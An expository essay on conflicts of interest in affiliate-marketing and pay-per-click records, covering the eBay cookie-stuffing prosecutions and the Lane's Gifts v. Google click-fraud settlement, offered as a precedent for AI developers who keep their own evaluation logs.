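# Self-reported conversions in affiliate marketing as a precedent for AI evaluation logs kept by developers

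## How an affiliate sale is recorded, and who gains from each record

Affiliate marketing is a form of online advertising in which a business pays outside parties a commission for each sale that a tracking system credits to them. These parties also supply part of the data used to assign credit, so they have a reason to skew it in their favor. Companies that build AI systems are in a similar position when they test their own models, keep the logs and publish the scores. This comparison is an inference, and neither field treats it as settled. But the advertising industry has dealt with the problem for some thirty years, and court files document a good part of that experience.

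The advertiser, also called the merchant, is the business with something to sell. An affiliate is an outside party, often a small website such as a travel blog, that sends shoppers to the advertiser in return for a commission. The two usually work through an affiliate network, a company that tracks clicks, credits sales, polices the affiliates and takes a fee. Some of the largest advertisers, including Amazon, do the tracking themselves. Shoppers generally don't notice these arrangements.

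### One sale, step by step

Amarasekara and Mathrani studied a car-rental company in New Zealand and Australia and built a working model of its affiliate programme in *Exploring Risk and Fraud Scenarios in Affiliate Marketing Technologies* (2015). They use the names Best Cars for the company, Connex for its American network and Globetrotter for one of its affiliates, a travel blog in Hong Kong.

Suppose a reader of Globetrotter clicks a banner for Best Cars. The link leads first to Connex, and its web address carries identification numbers for the affiliate, the advertiser and the offer. Connex's server saves those numbers and places a tracking cookie, a small file with a unique session number, in the reader's browser. It then forwards the browser to the Best Cars page. This redirect happens too fast for the reader to see.

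The reader may pick a car and pay that evening or two weeks later. When the payment confirmation page loads, code from Connex on that page sends Connex the session number, a transaction number and the total price. This message is the conversion record. A conversion is whatever action triggers payment to the affiliate, which is a booking here but can be an app install or a completed form elsewhere. Connex searches its database for a click with the same session number. If it finds one and the cookie is still valid, it calculates the commission and credits Globetrotter. If it finds none, it treats the booking as a direct sale and no affiliate earns anything.

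The advertiser then pays the network, and the network pays the affiliate, as *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018) outlines. The network charges for its services in addition to the commission. Commission Junction, a large network, used to list a price of $30 for every $100 of commission, according to *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2015).

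The chain breaks easily, and the affiliate often loses the commission. A shopper who clears the browser's cookies, or who reads the blog on one computer and books on another, looks like a direct customer. Networks have responded by requiring more than one report of each sale. The *Tracking Policy* of Awin, another network, requires both code on the advertiser's confirmation page and a message from the advertiser's server, which works regardless of what the browser blocks. Under the policy, an advertiser that removes the code by mistake, or for maintenance with less than 48 hours' notice, must compensate its affiliates.

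### Views, clicks, actions and the last click

*Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2024) describes three ways advertisers pay for online ads. They can pay per view (usually priced per thousand displays), per click or per action. Under payment per action, the advertiser pays only if a click leads to a purchase or some other agreed step. Affiliate commission is normally paid this way, at perhaps $5 or 10% of the purchase.

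The choice between payment per click and payment per action changes who has a reason to misreport. A website paid per click gains from recording more clicks. Under payment per action, the advertiser gains by underreporting conversions, because it pays for each one it reports. In Zhang and colleagues' economic model, this leaves an advertising platform with negligible earnings whenever the purchase happens on the advertiser's own site and the platform has to rely on the advertiser's report. Many platforms now restrict or ban payment per action. Instead, they usually let advertisers bid for conversions but pay for clicks. If an advertiser bids $10 per conversion and one in ten clicks is predicted to convert, it pays up to $1 per click. Affiliate programmes have mostly stayed with payment per action.

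When a shopper has clicked several affiliates' links, an attribution rule determines who gets credit for the sale. The usual one is the last-click rule, which gives the whole commission to the affiliate with the last recorded click before the purchase. Awin's *Tracking FAQs* describe this as the network's standard method, with a cookie that typically lasts 30 days. A blogger whose review persuaded the shopper gets nothing if the shopper then clicks a coupon site's affiliate link before checkout.

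The rule also rewards anyone who can make a click look later than it was. *Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) models advertising platforms that report their own clicks and can delay the report. Delaying is risky, since a report that arrives after the purchase earns nothing, but it is often profitable. The paper proves that, for two platforms with the same pattern of click times, the share of cases in which the rule credits the right platform can fall to (2 − √2)², or about 34%. If the platforms' patterns differ, accuracy can drop to almost zero. The paper proposes basing each platform's credit only on what the other platforms report, so that nobody gains by delaying. This raises the worst-case accuracy for two platforms with the same pattern to 75%.

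### Who writes which record

In an ordinary web programme, the advertiser's page reports the sale, not the affiliate, although people often describe affiliates as reporting their own sales. The affiliate may have no means of checking the report. Amarasekara and Mathrani point out that an affiliate can count the clicks that leave its site but has to trust others about how many became purchases. The advertiser can leave sales out. It may also influence the attribution, because the form in Awin's *Advertiser Tracking Guide/Standard Implementation* has a field where the advertiser names the channel it deems to have had the last click.

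The affiliate controls the click. *No Please, After You* (Snyder and Kanich) explains that the click comes from a page or software that the affiliate runs, and that the server receiving it generally cannot tell whether a person meant to visit. A page can even send the request without a click. The affiliate therefore has little control over whether a sale is recorded, but a great deal over who is credited with it.

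In lead generation, the paid party supplies much more. A website collects a form from someone who wants, say, a mortgage quote, and sells that person's contact details as a "lead" to a lender or a middleman. The seller therefore writes the record of the event and also vouches for the consumer's consent. *"Follow the Lead" Workshop*, a staff paper from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, adds that some of these websites buy leads from networks of smaller affiliates, which puts the buyer still further from the consumer. In a case that ended in a settlement, the FTC alleged that the lead seller Response Tree had tricked people into handing over their details and then passed them off as willing to receive telemarketing calls. The complaint also accused the company of falsifying lead data, according to Rothermel and Prapaisilp in *FTC Bans Lead Generator from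 Participating in Robocalls in $7 Million Settlement*.

App advertising falls in between. Code inside the advertiser's app reports the install, usually to a measurement company that the advertiser hires. Standard ad networks send that company data on every click, as Adjust's *What is a self-attributing network (SAN)* describes. Meta, Google, TikTok and several other large sellers do not share their click records. According to PPC Land's *Mobile measurement partner*, the measurement company sends each of them the device's advertising identifier and asks whether they have a matching ad contact. More than one may claim the same install, but the measurement company credits only one. An and colleagues see a wider shift in which, where redirects are no longer used, no intermediary logs the click and the advertiser depends on the click time that the seller of the ad reports.

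| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter what goes into it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click log in a web programme | Network, or an advertiser that does its own tracking | Affiliate, through its pages or software | Affiliate, from extra or later clicks; network, through its fee |
| Tracking cookie | Network or advertiser, in the shopper's browser | Any affiliate that triggers a newer link; shopper, by deleting it | Affiliate with the latest cookie |
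| Conversion record | Advertiser's page and server | Advertiser, by omission; anyone who places a sham order | Advertiser, from missing sales; affiliate and network, from extra ones |
| Commission statement | Network | Affiliate, through clicks; advertiser, through its rules on other channels | Affiliate that gets the credit; network |
| Lead | Website that collects the form | That website and its own suppliers | Seller of the lead |
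| Claim to an app install | Ad network with private click records | The same ad network | The same ad network |

The network's place in the table matters because many advertisers treat it as a neutral referee. Edelman (2012), in *Affiliate Marketing Abuses*, a set of slides for a trade conference, argued that if the advertiser's sales stayed the same, the advertiser would selfishly want lower commissions, while the affiliate and the network would both want higher ones. Edelman and Brandi calculate that a network charging 20% of commissions for managing a programme and another 30% for tracking earns an extra 50 cents for every dollar added to the advertiser's commission bill. A network that overlooks blatant fraud may lose the client, but in the meantime the same company keeps the log, enforces the rules and earns more when it credits affiliates with more commissions.

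### Three questions about a credited sale

A commission record can be wrong in quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together. Three questions keep them apart:

1. Did the event happen? Someone placed an order, paid for it and did not cancel.
2. Who caused it? A particular affiliate, or none, sent the shopper.
3. Would it have happened anyway, had there been no affiliate or advertisement?

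Snyder and Kanich distinguish between the last two when they list the difficulties of running a programme. Crediting the right affiliate keeps relations with affiliates fair, while refusing to pay for sales that would have happened anyway protects the advertiser's profit.

The advertiser's order database can show that a customer paid, but not who persuaded the customer to buy. Even a perfect log of every click would not show whether the shopper would have bought without the link. Finding that out requires comparing shoppers who were shown the advertisement with similar shoppers who were not.

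An incremental sale is one that would not have happened without the affiliate or the advertisement. Suppose a network credits an affiliate with 1,000 orders of $100 each, at a 5% commission. The advertiser pays $5,000, or $5 per order. If only 150 of those orders were incremental, the advertiser paid $33.33 per incremental sale. A network fee of $30 per $100 of commission raises that to $43.33.

The gap can make a loss look like a profit. If the advertiser makes $20 on each order before commission, its gain after paying the affiliate appears to be $15,000, based on the 1,000 orders in the statement. Counting only the 150 incremental orders, and leaving the network's fee aside, it loses $2,000 (150 × $20 − $5,000). The programme needs 250 incremental orders to break even. The record is still accurate in the sense that each of the 1,000 orders exists and each customer paid.

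Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, give this gap a formula. They work at TikTok, which buys advertising to attract new users. If *A* is the number of conversions credited to paid advertising and *Lift* is the number of additional conversions that the advertising produced, the share of the credit that is not incremental is

*C* = 1 − *Lift* / *A*.

In the example, *C* is 1 − 150/1,000, or 85%. It can be negative when advertising brings in customers whom the tracking misses. TikTok estimates *Lift* from experiments, and across several markets the credited figure consistently exceeded the experimental one. The experiments are too slow and expensive to run everywhere all the time, so the company uses occasional results to correct its daily attribution figures. After it used the corrected figures to adjust its spending, the measured value of *C* fell by about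 15 percentage points, though other things may have changed in the same period.

The last-click rule widens the gap. In research reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Berman argues that the rule leads websites to advertise to people who would buy the product anyway, because they are the most likely to produce a sale credited to the website.

### Why payment per sale looked safe

Edelman and Brandi open with the old complaint that advertisers pay up front and often get little for it. Paying per sale seemed to remove that risk. In 2005, *The Economist* called affiliate marketing "the holy grail of online advertising". The affiliate network LinkShare promised advertisers that they would pay only for a completed sale or similar action, and Commission Junction, another network, described the arrangement as "low risk".

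Edelman's slides list frauds that payment per sale was supposed to fix. One is the invisible banner, an advertisement that earns money per view although nobody can see it. Another is click fraud, committed by rooms full of hired people or by botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Under payment per sale, neither earns a commission unless somebody buys something, which costs money. The slides present the apparent conclusion as a question: "Merchant can safely partner with anyone?" Many advertisers acted as if the answer were yes, accepting affiliates they had never met, some in remote countries, with no assets or reputation to lose.

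But the argument deals only with whether the sale happened. An affiliate can collect unearned commission without inventing a buyer. In most of the schemes that Edelman and Brandi describe, the affiliate targets people who are already about to buy and puts its cookie in their browsers before they pay. The orders are genuine, so an advertiser that checks them against its own books will find nothing wrong.

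## Cookie stuffing: clicks recorded without a click

Cookie stuffing means putting an affiliate's tracking cookie into the browser of someone who never clicked the affiliate's link. It relies on the fact that when a person opens a web page, the browser automatically requests dozens of other addresses listed in the page's code, for items such as pictures, fonts and small embedded pages.

A dishonest affiliate puts its affiliate link where the address of a picture should be. When the browser requests the picture, the tracking server receives the affiliate's identification number, just as it would after a click, and returns a cookie. Nobody notices the missing picture because the affiliate has made the space for it one pixel wide and one pixel high. Snyder and Kanich list other methods, including invisible frames, scripts that redirect the browser, and malware on the shopper's computer. The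 affiliate may own the page or may have broken into somebody else's. Every method makes the browser visit the affiliate link, because otherwise the affiliate would get no credit. The server's log is therefore an accurate list of requests, but it is a mistake to treat each request as a person's choice.

Some days later, the shopper independently visits the advertiser's site and buys something. When eBay sued over such a scheme, it described these later visits as intentional in a complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The purchase was real, but the stuffer was falsely credited with it. If the shopper had earlier clicked an honest affiliate's link, the last-click rule moved the commission from that affiliate to the stuffer. Otherwise, eBay paid a commission when it should have paid none.

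eBay (2009) noted in a court brief about the same scheme that most stuffed cookies earn nothing, because most people who receive one do not go on to buy. But each extra cookie costs the affiliate almost nothing, so the scheme is profitable if it reaches enough browsers. It should work best against a very popular advertiser, where many people will shop anyway.

### eBay's two largest affiliates

Shawn Hogan, who ran Digital Point Solutions, was eBay's top-earning affiliate, and Brian Dunning was second, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*. Dunning and his brother owned the company Kessler's Flying Circus. Both men worked through the network Commission Junction. eBay paid them when a visitor they had referred bought something or registered as a new user. Digital Point Solutions' *Reply Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Second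 Amended Complaint* (2009) quotes eBay's rules as requiring "an affirmative action, clicking on your properly coded-link".

Dunning gave away two small programs for people to add to their own web pages. ProfileMaps showed the location of visitors to a profile on the social network MySpace, and WhoLinked listed the sites that linked to a blog. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay*, both contained code that put his company's cookie in the browser of anyone who opened a page carrying the program. The visitor didn't see anything from eBay or click on anything.

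The two affiliates also avoided stuffing cookies on computers near the headquarters of eBay and Commission Junction, according to the indictments, which Edelman summarizes in *Affiliate Fraud Litigation Index*. eBay alleged that they stuffed each computer only once, so an investigator who reloaded a suspicious page would see nothing odd. Similarly, some affiliates of the clothing retailer Lands' End had registered misspellings of its web address, sent each visitor through an affiliate link once, and afterwards shown a message about technical difficulties. When a Commission Junction employee asked Hogan in 2005 about possible cookie stuffing, he blamed a coding error and said he had fixed it.

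The schemes ended in June 2007, when eBay investigated, and the FBI seized the affiliates' computers soon after. MarTech reports that the FBI began pursuing the two men in 2006. In *How eBay can fix their affiliate marketing program to prevent abuse*, Dunning attributes that date to a typing error in a court filing.

Commission Junction sued first, in January 2008. It had paid Dunning's company $565,517.84 for one month, and eBay had refused to reimburse it. Commission Junction settled for $25,000. eBay sued both affiliates that August, demanding compensatory, treble and punitive damages. Goldman (2008), in *eBay Cracks Down on Cookie Stuffing*, wrote that such suits were very rare, since advertisers usually cancel any unpaid commissions and write off the rest. He also noted that eBay did not disclose its losses. Some of eBay's legal theories made him nervous, including the idea that the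 defendants had caused shoppers to make a misrepresentation to eBay's servers, though he could not think of a law that fitted cookie stuffing better.

Prosecutors obtained indictments against both men in June 2010. Hogan pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2012 and Dunning in April 2013, according to the court dates in Edelman's index. In 2014 Hogan received five months in prison and a $25,000 fine, and Dunning received fifteen months. Dunning had reached a private settlement with eBay, so the court ordered no restitution.

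Hogan had made far more from eBay than Dunning but got a shorter sentence. In the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2014), prosecutors expected Dunning to ask for the same leniency as a defendant in a related case, whom they did not name. They wrote that this defendant had earned a substantial reduction for reasons known to the court, and they asked for 27 months for Dunning.

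The defendant in a third prosecution, Christopher Kennedy, wrote and sold Saucekit, a program that stuffed cookies for other eBay affiliates. It sent the traffic through the links of many seemingly unconnected buyers, which would make any one account look less suspicious. One buyer earned nearly $10,000 a month. Kennedy received six months in prison and had to repay eBay $407,934.39.

### How much of the money was unearned

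The sums in the Hogan and Dunning cases measure different things.

| Sum | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About $28 million | All of Hogan's commissions from eBay | Court documents, as reported by MarTech |
| More than $15.5 million | Hogan's commissions, January 2006 to June 2007 | Hogan's indictment |
| More than $5.3 million | Dunning's commissions, January 2006 to June 2007 | Dunning's indictment |
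| About $5.2 million | Commissions to Dunning's company from eBay's US programme, about May 2006 to June 2007 | Dunning's plea agreement |
| $200,000 to $400,000 | The part of the $5.2 million treated as fraudulent at sentencing | Agreement between Dunning and the prosecutors |

By the last figure, fraud accounted for between 4% and 8% of what eBay paid Dunning's company in that period. But nobody established that the company had earned the rest. When Dunning pleaded guilty, he kept the right to dispute how much of the money came from stuffing, and the court scheduled a hearing on the question, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Pleads Guilty To Defrauding ebay* (2013). The two sides later agreed on a range, which was enough because federal sentencing guidelines sort losses into bands.

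It would have been hard to reach a precise answer, because Dunning's programs also displayed real eBay advertisements, and some visitors presumably clicked on them. Genuine and stuffed clicks left the same kind of entry in the log, and the purchases that followed looked alike too.

eBay's way around this, as its brief explains, was to measure the time between the arrival of each cookie and the purchase. It then compared purchases by properly referred users with those that came through the two schemes. The brief calls this a complex analysis, but the idea behind it is probably simple. Someone who clicks an advertisement because they want the product tends to buy soon. Someone with a stuffed cookie buys whenever they would have bought anyway.

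An example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison can do. Suppose that 80% of purchases after honest clicks occur on the first day, and that purchases after stuffing are spread evenly over a seven-day cookie, so that one in seven (about 14%) occurs on the first day. If an affiliate's first-day share is 50%, the stuffed share *s* of its credited purchases satisfies

0.80 × (1 − *s*) + 0.14 × *s* = 0.50,

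which gives *s* ≈ 45%. If the honest first-day share is really 70%, the answer falls to about 36%. The method thus estimates a total, the total depends on the choice of honest baseline, and no individual purchase becomes identifiable as stolen.

The defendants argued that eBay had sued too late because it had held the telltale data since April 2004. eBay answered that the data was "only meaningful after the fraud was uncovered". eBay had an interest in saying so, since its claims might otherwise have expired, but the answer is plausible because the comparison needs a set of purchases already known to be suspect. eBay could make the comparison only because it had kept the raw times. By analogy, an AI developer's test transcripts may be worth keeping in full before anyone knows what to look for in them, though this inference goes beyond the arguments in the case.

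Even the rough proportion is disputed in Hogan's case. He wrote in 2010 that his advertising network displayed tens of millions of eBay advertisements a day, and he attributed his commissions to them. Dunning says that an affiliate, apparently Hogan, earned about $1 million a month while showing no advertisements, only eBay's invisible pixel. If Hogan is right, eBay got a good deal of real advertising for the $28 million it paid.

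### What eBay's staff knew

Both men later said people at eBay knew about the stuffing. Hogan wrote that eBay staff had told him the programme's rules were "a bit of a facade" and had suggested ways to avoid trouble with outside examiners. He also said he had given one employee $50,000 for a new car and had given others gifts such as a laptop and a plasma television. Edelman reproduces these statements in the index.

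Dunning says that his programme manager at eBay discussed such matters only by phone, and once told him to make a redirect "just a little bit smarter". He later took this to mean that it should never fire twice for the same computer. He also says that Edelman was then testing affiliates for eBay as an outside contractor, and that eBay staff passed him Edelman's reports with advice on avoiding detection. Eventually, he claims, they told him the addresses where Edelman worked. If Dunning is right about the contract, Edelman was involved in the events that the index covers. Dunning denies that he or anyone at his company gave gifts.

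eBay did not answer these points one by one. A spokesperson's statement, printed in EcommerceBytes' *eBay Responds to Allegations of Convicted Affiliate Member*, said that the company did not tolerate illegal behavior and was pleased that justice had been served. In its 2009 brief eBay had presented itself as the victim of false assurances.

Both sides agree that while the schemes were running, Todd Dunning, a co-defendant, told an eBay employee that Hogan was stuffing cookies. Brian Dunning calls this a detailed and provable report and says that eBay kept paying for another year. eBay says that Todd Dunning retracted the statement and that it had no other evidence against Hogan at the time. According to Brian Dunning, eBay staff also told the FBI that they could not reproduce the stuffing until they used a proxy server, which relays requests through a computer in another location. He is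 paraphrasing an interview that is not in the public record, but the detail fits, because a tester at eBay's headquarters would have been in the area that the affiliates avoided.

Parts of Dunning's account are weak. He says that one of eBay's lawyers invented the term "cookie stuffing" for the 2008 lawsuit, but he also quotes an earlier warning in which Edelman uses it. He theorises that eBay wanted the cookies so that it could track which websites its customers visited. He thinks the events he describes support this, but he concedes that he has no evidence for his further claim that eBay was hiding the tracking from its shareholders or regulators. An FBI agent reported that Dunning had called the programme "stupid" and himself "clever" for taking advantage of it, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that eBay approved.

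Hogan and Dunning's claims that eBay staff encouraged them were never tested at trial, because both men pleaded guilty. Hogan said he had already spent millions on lawyers and that a deal was cheaper than a trial, even if he might have won. MarTech reports that the two men were unable to prove their claims, but that doesn't clear eBay's staff. It is also unproven whether any encouragement came from a few employees or was approved higher up. Dunning suggests that different departments at eBay may have wanted different things.

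The defendants' story at least gives a believable motive for keeping them in the programme. People who run an affiliate programme can cite the sales credited to it as evidence of their success, and stuffed cookies add to those sales. Dunning says that eBay's programme paid out about $6 million a month on average. According to the indictments, he and Hogan together received at least $20.8 million in 18 months, or nearly $1.2 million a month, which is almost a fifth of those payouts. A manager who expelled them would have had to report a sudden fall in affiliate sales, even if eBay's total sales hardly changed. Dunning also says that public companies use high payouts to show shareholders how aggressively they are marketing, but he offers no documents to support this.

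eBay had hired Commission Junction partly to catch fraud. Edelman found that, according to the network's internal correspondence, it learned of the violations by Dunning's company from eBay and not through its own investigations. Dunning, by contrast, says that Commission Junction sent him a warning a month before the FBI raid and that his manager at eBay had it dealt with. He recommends that the people who deal with affiliates should not also receive the security reports and approve the payments. He has a grievance against eBay, but this advice holds up whether or not his story is true.

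eBay later changed how it paid. In 2009 it replaced its flat payments per action with a scheme called "quality click pricing", which made it harder for affiliates to work out what eBay owed them. It also cut the period in which a referral could earn commission from seven days to 24 hours. In the invented example above, that cut would cost a stuffer six-sevenths of its income and an honest affiliate only a fifth.

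### How common stuffing was

Court cases cover only the affiliates who got caught, and mostly the big ones. Snyder and Kanich tried to measure cookie stuffing from outside, using web traffic from a large university on the US East Coast in January and February 2014. Their data included 2.3 billion requests for pages and files, but not the contents of the pages. They arranged the requests into browsing sessions, which showed what page a person was on before an affiliate link opened and how long the person stayed on the retailer's site afterwards.

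They first judged 1,141 sessions by hand, visiting the referring pages that still existed. They used those judgments to build a test that marked a referral as fraudulent if it met three conditions: the browser spent less than two seconds on the referring page, it then spent less than two seconds on the retailer's site, and the referring site did not offer an encrypted connection. The test matched the human judgments 93.3% of the time. When it didn't, it had more often missed a fraud than marked an honest affiliate's referral as fraudulent.

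| Amazon's programme, two months | Total | Marked fraudulent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 3,664 | 1,396 | 38.1% |
| Referrals | 15,652 | 2,782 | 17.8% |
| Credited conversions | 955 | 174 | 18.2% |

More than a third of Amazon's affiliates appeared to stuff cookies, but they obtained less than a fifth of the credit. At GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, the test marked 19 of 24 affiliates as fraudulent, and none of the 19 was credited with a conversion. None of the shoppers in Amazon's 174 fraudulent conversions had followed an honest affiliate's link in the previous 24 hours, so the stuffers were collecting commissions that Amazon would not otherwise have owed to anyone.

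These numbers are rough. Amazon encrypted its checkout pages, so the study counted a conversion when someone put an item in the cart, and many of those people may never have paid. The study labeled an affiliate fraudulent after one suspicious referral, and a single person could hold several affiliate accounts. It also left out Commission Junction, the network in the eBay case, because its traffic was mostly encrypted and its links were hard to recognize.

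For *Affiliate Crookies* (2015), Chachra, Savage and Voelker had a browser automatically visit hundreds of thousands of websites where they expected to find fraud, and recorded every affiliate cookie it received. They found relatively little stuffing, and it targeted large affiliate networks much more often than programmes that retailers ran themselves. Their results differ from Snyder and Kanich's partly because the two teams counted different things. Chachra's team started from websites, while Snyder and Kanich started from affiliates whose links real people's browsers had opened.

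Both studies describe the web of a decade ago. Most sites now encrypt their traffic, so a university's network logs would no longer show which affiliate link a browser had opened. Repeating Snyder and Kanich's measurement would require data from the browser or the retailer.

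## Click fraud: bills drawn from the seller's own click log

In search advertising, the company that bills for clicks also keeps the click log, whereas cookie stuffers put false clicks into a log that somebody else kept. Google began selling search advertisements by the click in February 2002, through its AdWords programme. An advertiser chooses search terms, a daily budget and the most it will pay for a click, and Google charges for each click that its servers record and its filters accept. In March 2003 Google added AdSense, which puts advertisements on other people's websites and gives the owners a share of the price of each click.

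### Two parties that gain from a bad click

AdSense gives website owners a reason to click on the advertisements on their own pages. According to *Google's Click-Fraud Crackdown* (Schneier, 2006), Google can easily spot an owner who sits at a computer clicking. Cleverer owners fake a range of internet addresses or secretly install software on strangers' computers to do the clicking. An advertiser's rivals sometimes click too, to use up the advertiser's budget.

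Google's conflict is different because it can profit by billing for doubtful clicks, without faking any. Google (2007) estimated that it gave up more than $100 million a year in revenue for each percentage point of clicks it threw out. On an AdSense site, a cheating owner and Google, which polices the owner, both earn money from the same click.

Google denied in 2006 that it gained from click fraud, arguing that its business would not be viable unless it fought invalid clicks. At Stanford that March, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had said that if nobody policed click fraud, advertisers would notice that their clicks were bad and bid less, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Ghosemajumder (2006), a Google manager, responded to the resulting coverage in *"Let click fraud happen"?*, writing that Schmidt was answering a hypothetical question and had gone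 on to say that Google does try to eliminate the fraud.

The hypothetical argument is partly right. If a genuine click is worth $1 to an advertiser and one click in five is fake, the average click is worth 80 cents, and an advertiser that bids accordingly loses nothing. But the advertiser has to track its sales carefully to learn the proportion of fake clicks, and it overpays until it knows. And if a rival uses up a small shop's budget with fake clicks in one morning, the shop loses the money before prices can adjust.

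### Lane's Gifts v. Google

In February 2005, Lane's Gifts and Collectibles (a shop in Texarkana) and Caulfield Investigations sued Google, Yahoo, Time Warner and eight other companies in an Arkansas state court. They claimed that the companies had billed advertisers for clicks that did not come from real customers. The court let the case proceed as a class action on behalf of advertisers.

Until Google announced a settlement in March 2006, advertisers could ask for a refund only for clicks in the previous 60 days. Wong (2006) explained on the company's blog, in *Lane's Gifts v. Google*, that the settlement would let them claim for clicks going back to 2002, but that credits and lawyers' fees together could not exceed $90 million. Judge Joe Griffin approved the deal that July, with up to $60 million for advertisers and $30 million for the lawyers. Advertisers received their share as credits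 for buying more advertisements from Google, which did not admit liability.

CBS News' *Google Settles Fraud Case For $90M* put the credits at $4.50 for every $1,000 spent, while The Honolulu Advertiser's *Google settles 'click' fraud suit for $90 million* (2006) put them at $3.80. The lower figure matches $60 million divided by the $15.7 billion that CBS News said the advertisements had earned since 2001.

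Whether the settlement was fair depended on how much Google had overcharged, which nobody knew. Greg Hallman of the University of Texas, an expert for the objectors, said the credits would cover only a small fraction of the overpayment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Approves $90 Million Click-Fraud Settlement*. MediaPost also mentioned a report that search marketers believed about 15% of all clicks were invalid. Even if they were right, the overcharge would have been smaller than 15%, because Google had removed some of those clicks before billing.

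The court received more than 70 objections. Smaller companies complained that they lacked the resources to prove their losses, and Griffin answered that they only had to provide information to the best of their knowledge. 556 advertisers opted out. A lawyer for Google said 19 of the company's 20 largest advertisers had agreed to the deal.

### What the court's expert could see

The settlement allowed an outside expert to examine Google's detection methods, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*. The expert was Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University. He disclosed that he had once consulted for Click Forensics, a firm that audited clicks for advertisers. His report reached the court less than a week before the judge approved the settlement.

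In *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, Tuzhilin says he visited Google three times and interviewed more than a dozen members of its Click Quality team, which had about a dozen engineers and two dozen investigators. He read internal descriptions of the filters and the refund process, studied performance charts, and watched staff demonstrate their tools and carry out investigations. This was far more than any advertiser had seen. But Google supplied the documents, and the materials he lists do not include a raw click log that he could test for himself.

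Tuzhilin's history of the filters rests mostly on what staff told him, some of which he calls "folklore". None of the team had worked on click fraud when AdWords began, and the one person from that period still at Google was on extended leave. Google had started with three filters and added no others until the summer of 2003, although some of the later ones looked basic and obvious to him in hindsight. He found too little information to judge whether Google's efforts were reasonable in that first year and a half, which the settlement also covered.

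### The Fundamental Problem

Tuzhilin's report is probably most useful for explaining why nobody could resolve the dispute by looking at the log. He calls this the Fundamental Problem of paying by the click.

Google defined invalid clicks as those made by prohibited means and intended to inflate the count artificially. As with cookie stuffing, the log does not show intent. Some cases are still clear. A click that ends in a purchase is valid, and Google could recognize certain clicking programs with near certainty. But someone might look at an advertisement, go elsewhere, and then click on it again to be sure, without caring that the advertiser may pay twice. No software can apply the definition to that second click. Tuzhilin concludes that nobody can measure the true rate of invalid clicks and that published rates are "guesstimates at best". Google objected that one popular figure, 30%, came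 from a single advertising campaign observed for ten days. The same study found 8% and 10% in two other campaigns.

Google therefore needs rules that a computer can apply. Some detect unusual activity. For example, if people normally click on an advertisement four times a week and somebody clicks 100 times, the filter discards the clicks. Others list fixed conditions. In practice, a click is invalid if it meets the conditions that Google's engineers have written.

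If Google publishes these rules, cheats can stay just inside them. A website owner who knew that the limit was, say, 20 clicks a week from one address would stop at 19. If Google keeps the rules secret, advertisers cannot check or dispute their bills. In 2006 Google told advertisers how many clicks it had filtered out each day but refused to say whether it had counted any particular click as valid, so an advertiser who found a suspicious click in its own records could not find out whether it had paid for it. Secret test questions in AI may create a similar dilemma, though this is an inference.

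Google and the advertiser also each hold only part of the evidence. Google sees clicks and searches across many websites, but often cannot see what visitors do after they reach the advertiser's site. The advertiser sees what visitors do on its own site but little else.

Tuzhilin suggests two partial solutions, neither of which provides the missing definition. Advertisers can trust the search company despite its conflict of interest, or they can hire independent auditors, whose methods Google (2006) attacked the following month.

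### The errors that Google could not count

The usual way to evaluate a filter is to compare its decisions with the truth. Tuzhilin sets out the four possible results in a standard table:

| | Filter marks the click invalid, so the advertiser does not pay | Filter marks the click valid, so the advertiser pays |
|---|---|---|
| **The click is really invalid** | True positive | False negative |
| **The click is really valid** | False positive | True negative |

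A false negative costs the advertiser money. A false positive costs Google money, and also costs the website owner money if the click came through AdSense. The error rate for *N* clicks is the total number of false positives and false negatives, divided by *N*.

Google knew how many clicks it had filtered and how many it had billed, but not how many in each group were genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it filtered 80 of 1,000 clicks and billed the other 920. Its records would look the same whether its error rate was 3% or 13%. The rate is 3% if 10 of the filtered clicks were genuine and 20 of the billed ones were not. If 120 of the billed clicks were not genuine, instead of 20, the rate is 13%, and about one in eight of the clicks that advertisers paid for was worthless.

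Tuzhilin asked why the team had not sampled clicks and worked out which were valid. They told him that doing this systematically and without bias was extremely difficult. He thought it was hard but possible, and noted that publishing error rates might expose Google to criticism of its methods. He called the decision not to try reasonable, but said he did not fully agree with it.

Google later said that it marked less than 10% of all clicks as invalid, and that fewer than 0.02% were invalid clicks it had missed until an advertiser complained. It presented the second rate as the measure of harm to advertisers. But that rate included a click only if an advertiser noticed it, reported it and persuaded Google that it was invalid, so the true rate of false negatives could be much higher. The first rate has problems too. Google pointed out that one attacker could raise it by aiming a million dollars'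 worth of clicks at an advertiser with a $10 daily budget, even if the filters caught them all.

### The second click of a double-click

Some people double-click on everything, a habit they picked up from older versions of Windows. When they double-click an advertisement, the log records two clicks a fraction of a second apart. The second click is worthless to the advertiser, even though nobody has tried to cheat, because the visitor has had no time to become more likely to buy.

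Until March 2005 Google charged for both clicks of a double-click. It had filtered out third and later clicks since 2002, so it already had a way to recognize rapid repeats. Google's managers discussed the financial effect before changing the policy, because the company had shareholders and the change would noticeably reduce its total revenue. Tuzhilin does not give the amount. He approves of the change but writes that it is "not clear to me why it took Google so long". Lane's Gifts sued the month before the change took effect, though Tuzhilin doesn't connect the two events.

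Google moved a class of clicks from the billed column to the filtered one, while visitors' behavior and the log's accuracy stayed the same. Its published rate of under 10% supposedly held in every quarter before and after, so that ceiling was too loose to reveal a change that affected the whole company's revenue.

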